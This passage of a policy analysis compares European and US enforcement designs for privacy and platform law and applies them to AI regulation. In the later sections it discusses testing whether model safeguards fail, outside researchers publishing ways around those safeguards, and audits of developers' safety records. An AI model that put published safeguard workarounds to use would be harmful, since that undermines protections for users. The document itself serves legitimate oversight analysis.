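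Damages for individuals are small. In November 2024, Germany's Federal Court of Justice said about €100 could be appropriate for people whose only harm was losing control of their data when outsiders copied it from Facebook. If all of the roughly six million people affected in Germany received €100, Meta would owe about €600 million, more than twice the €265 million that Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined it over the same incident. Only a small fraction have sued. Awards also vary widely. A Leipzig court gave one user €5,000 in July 2025 over Meta's tracking on other websites.

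Lawsuits can uncover hidden practices where courts make companies hand over documents. In September 2025, a jury in San Francisco ordered Google to pay about $425 million because it kept collecting data from other companies' apps after users switched off a tracking setting. The jury saw internal emails as well as technical evidence. However, the case took five years, and few courts in the EU give claimants such broad access to a company's files.

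Private groups can also sue for a change in the product instead of money. The Dutch campaign group Bits of Freedom sued Meta under the DSA over feeds that rely on profiling, and Meta introduced a new interface for Facebook and Instagram in the Netherlands. Fabbri notes that Meta gave no technical justification for its old design at the first hearing. On appeal, Meta dropped its objections to changing the interface.

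### Eight designs side by side

Nobody has run a controlled comparison of these designs. Authorities choose a procedure partly based on the case, so easier cases may well have gone to the faster designs. The last column of the table rates the strength of the evidence about each design, not how well the design works.

| Design | Finds unreported gaps | Time to a binding measure | Conduct changed | Survived in court | Evidence |
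|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint-led work | If someone notices an effect | From months to ten years | Often for the complainant, less clearly for others | Mixed | Moderate: many cases, little follow-up |
| Sweeps | Yes, if visible from outside | Letters usually suffice | Yes, on the points tested | Rarely tested | Moderate: 1,000 websites, no comparison group |
| Urgent orders | Mostly visible faults | Days to weeks | Quickly, but often superficially | Few rulings | Weak: a handful of cases |
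| One-stop-shop | Sometimes; TikTok's servers came to light through TikTok | 32 to 43 months in three large cases | Mixed | Many challenges pending | Moderate: detailed records, few large cases |
| Central enforcement (DSA) | Yes, through tests and outside research | 19 and 24 months for the two fines | Promised, not yet verified | X's appeals pending | Weak: two fines |
| Direct national action (French cookies) | Yes, if visible from outside | Two to three years | Yes, on the practice named | Earlier fines upheld | Moderate: repeated cases, one country |
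| FTC orders | Rarely under the old assessors, more under the new | 6 and 16 months after exposure | Uncertain | Courts approved the settlements | Weak: a few companies |
| Compensation claims | Where courts force disclosure | Often years | Seldom, except through injunctions | Rulings vary widely | Weak for conduct |

The times in the table are not strictly comparable. The FTC times start when someone exposed the breach, while most of the others start with a complaint or a formal opening. Facebook's breach had already lasted for years when it was exposed. The DSA fines look faster than those under the one-stop-shop, but officials could test X's archive from their desks and couldn't have found TikTok's servers that way. Zhou blames the GDPR's reliance on national authorities for inconsistent and inefficient enforcement. The inconsistency is well documented, but we can't tell from these cases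 how much of the delay the procedure causes.

Cookies allow a slightly fairer comparison, because the British and French regulators were dealing with the same kind of fault. Britain's ICO got hundreds of websites to correct theirs within about a year, mostly by letter, while France spent two years on Shein alone. But the French decisions, unlike the British letters, had to withstand an appeal, and they also punished past conduct, which a letter can't do. The British sweep looks better for getting a visible fault fixed, but it probably isn't enough for a company that returns with a new practice each time.

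### What carries over to AI rules

A sweep is the obvious choice for checking documents that every developer must publish, such as summaries of training data. But companies may improve only the document, and officials who check only documents may not notice. Even a check limited to documents can miss a lot if it is careless, as happened under New York's hiring law. The AI Office could limit both problems by having a second team recheck a random sample and by asking the sampled companies for the records behind their statements. Developers would then have a reason to make their summaries accurate, because they couldn't predict whether they would be sampled.

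The Temu method suits rules about outputs. A testing organisation would compare the model's answers with the developer's risk report. If the developer reports that a safeguard blocks nearly all requests of some kind, but the safeguard fails in half of 500 ordinary attempts, the report is wrong whatever the exact failure rate. Developers will object that testers can pick prompts until something fails, and that a few bad answers prove little about a system with millions of users. That would be a fair complaint if the Office claimed to know how often the model fails. The Office should fix its test plan in advance, keep every result and give the developer the full set. It should also publish the sample size, which the Commission didn't do in its announcement about Temu.

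Outside researchers could do more of this testing. Much of the strongest evidence about X's archive came from one academic and 151 volunteers. An equivalent for AI would give approved researchers accounts that the developer can't suspend for probing its model. Some would publish ways around the safeguards that attackers could use. Requiring researchers to report such findings to the developer and the Office first, and to wait before publishing, would reduce that risk without weakening enforcement much.

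An outside assessor is the most practical choice for checking the original test records when a developer has a duty to follow a safety framework. The developer would normally choose and pay this assessor, as Facebook did with PwC, and an assessor who wants the next contract has a reason to be lenient. The DSA has a similar weakness because platforms pay for their own audits, and the national regulators doubted the one that X proposed.

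Who pays the assessor matters less than who can dismiss it and what it has to do. The Office could choose the firm and set its fee, and the developer could pay it. The contract could require the assessor to pick at random from the tests the developer promised, trace each one to its raw results and send the report to the Office before the developer can edit it. Facebook's second order came close to this, and the assessor appointed under it found faults. A harder problem is that few organisations can assess the most capable models, and those that can often depend on developers' goodwill for access. The Commission's power under Article 92 to appoint experts and demand access would reduce that dependence.

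The FTC's other useful feature is the company-specific order. The amended AI Act's binding commitments could serve the same purpose for AI systems, since a regulator can check whether a company ran a specific test it promised to run before each release. Critics can point out that the company drafts its own remedy and avoids a finding that it broke the law. The Commission accepted X's plan although its own advisory board had called it insufficient. The Office should accept a commitment only if it names results that an outsider could check, and it should reopen the case when a check fails. It should still make a formal finding for a serious or deliberate breach, because other developers need to know what the law requires.

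None of the eight designs has much of a record on anything comparable to the internal use of unreleased models. The closest is a combination of an assessor with continuous access and a senior executive who personally certifies the company's statements. Developers would have some reason to worry about leaks, because an assessor who has read one company's plans may later work for another. American bank supervisors have long kept examiners inside the largest banks under strict confidentiality rules, so the problem is manageable. An executive could certify in good faith something false that subordinates told him, but having to certify it personally would give him a reason to ask them for proof. In the EU, both designs would depend on whether the AI Act covers unreleased models used internally.

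Urgent orders suit an AI product that is causing harm now, such as a chatbot that produces sexual images of real people. They would do little about a safety test that a developer skipped last year. An authority that acts within days will sometimes be wrong, and a mistaken order can lose a company customers it can't easily win back. A short time limit and a list of conditions for lifting the order reduce this harm, as Italy's order against OpenAI showed.

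Compensation claims will help mainly where an AI system has injured someone. The AI Act has no counterpart to Article 82 of the GDPR, as Picart-Cartron explains, so a claimant has to use the EU's revised rules on defective products, which cover software and apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. The claimant must generally show a defect and an injury. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, which could reveal a developer's test records after an accident. Companies may respond by keeping fewer records, but the rules partly guard against this by letting a court presume that a product was defective if the manufacturer fails to produce evidence the court ordered.
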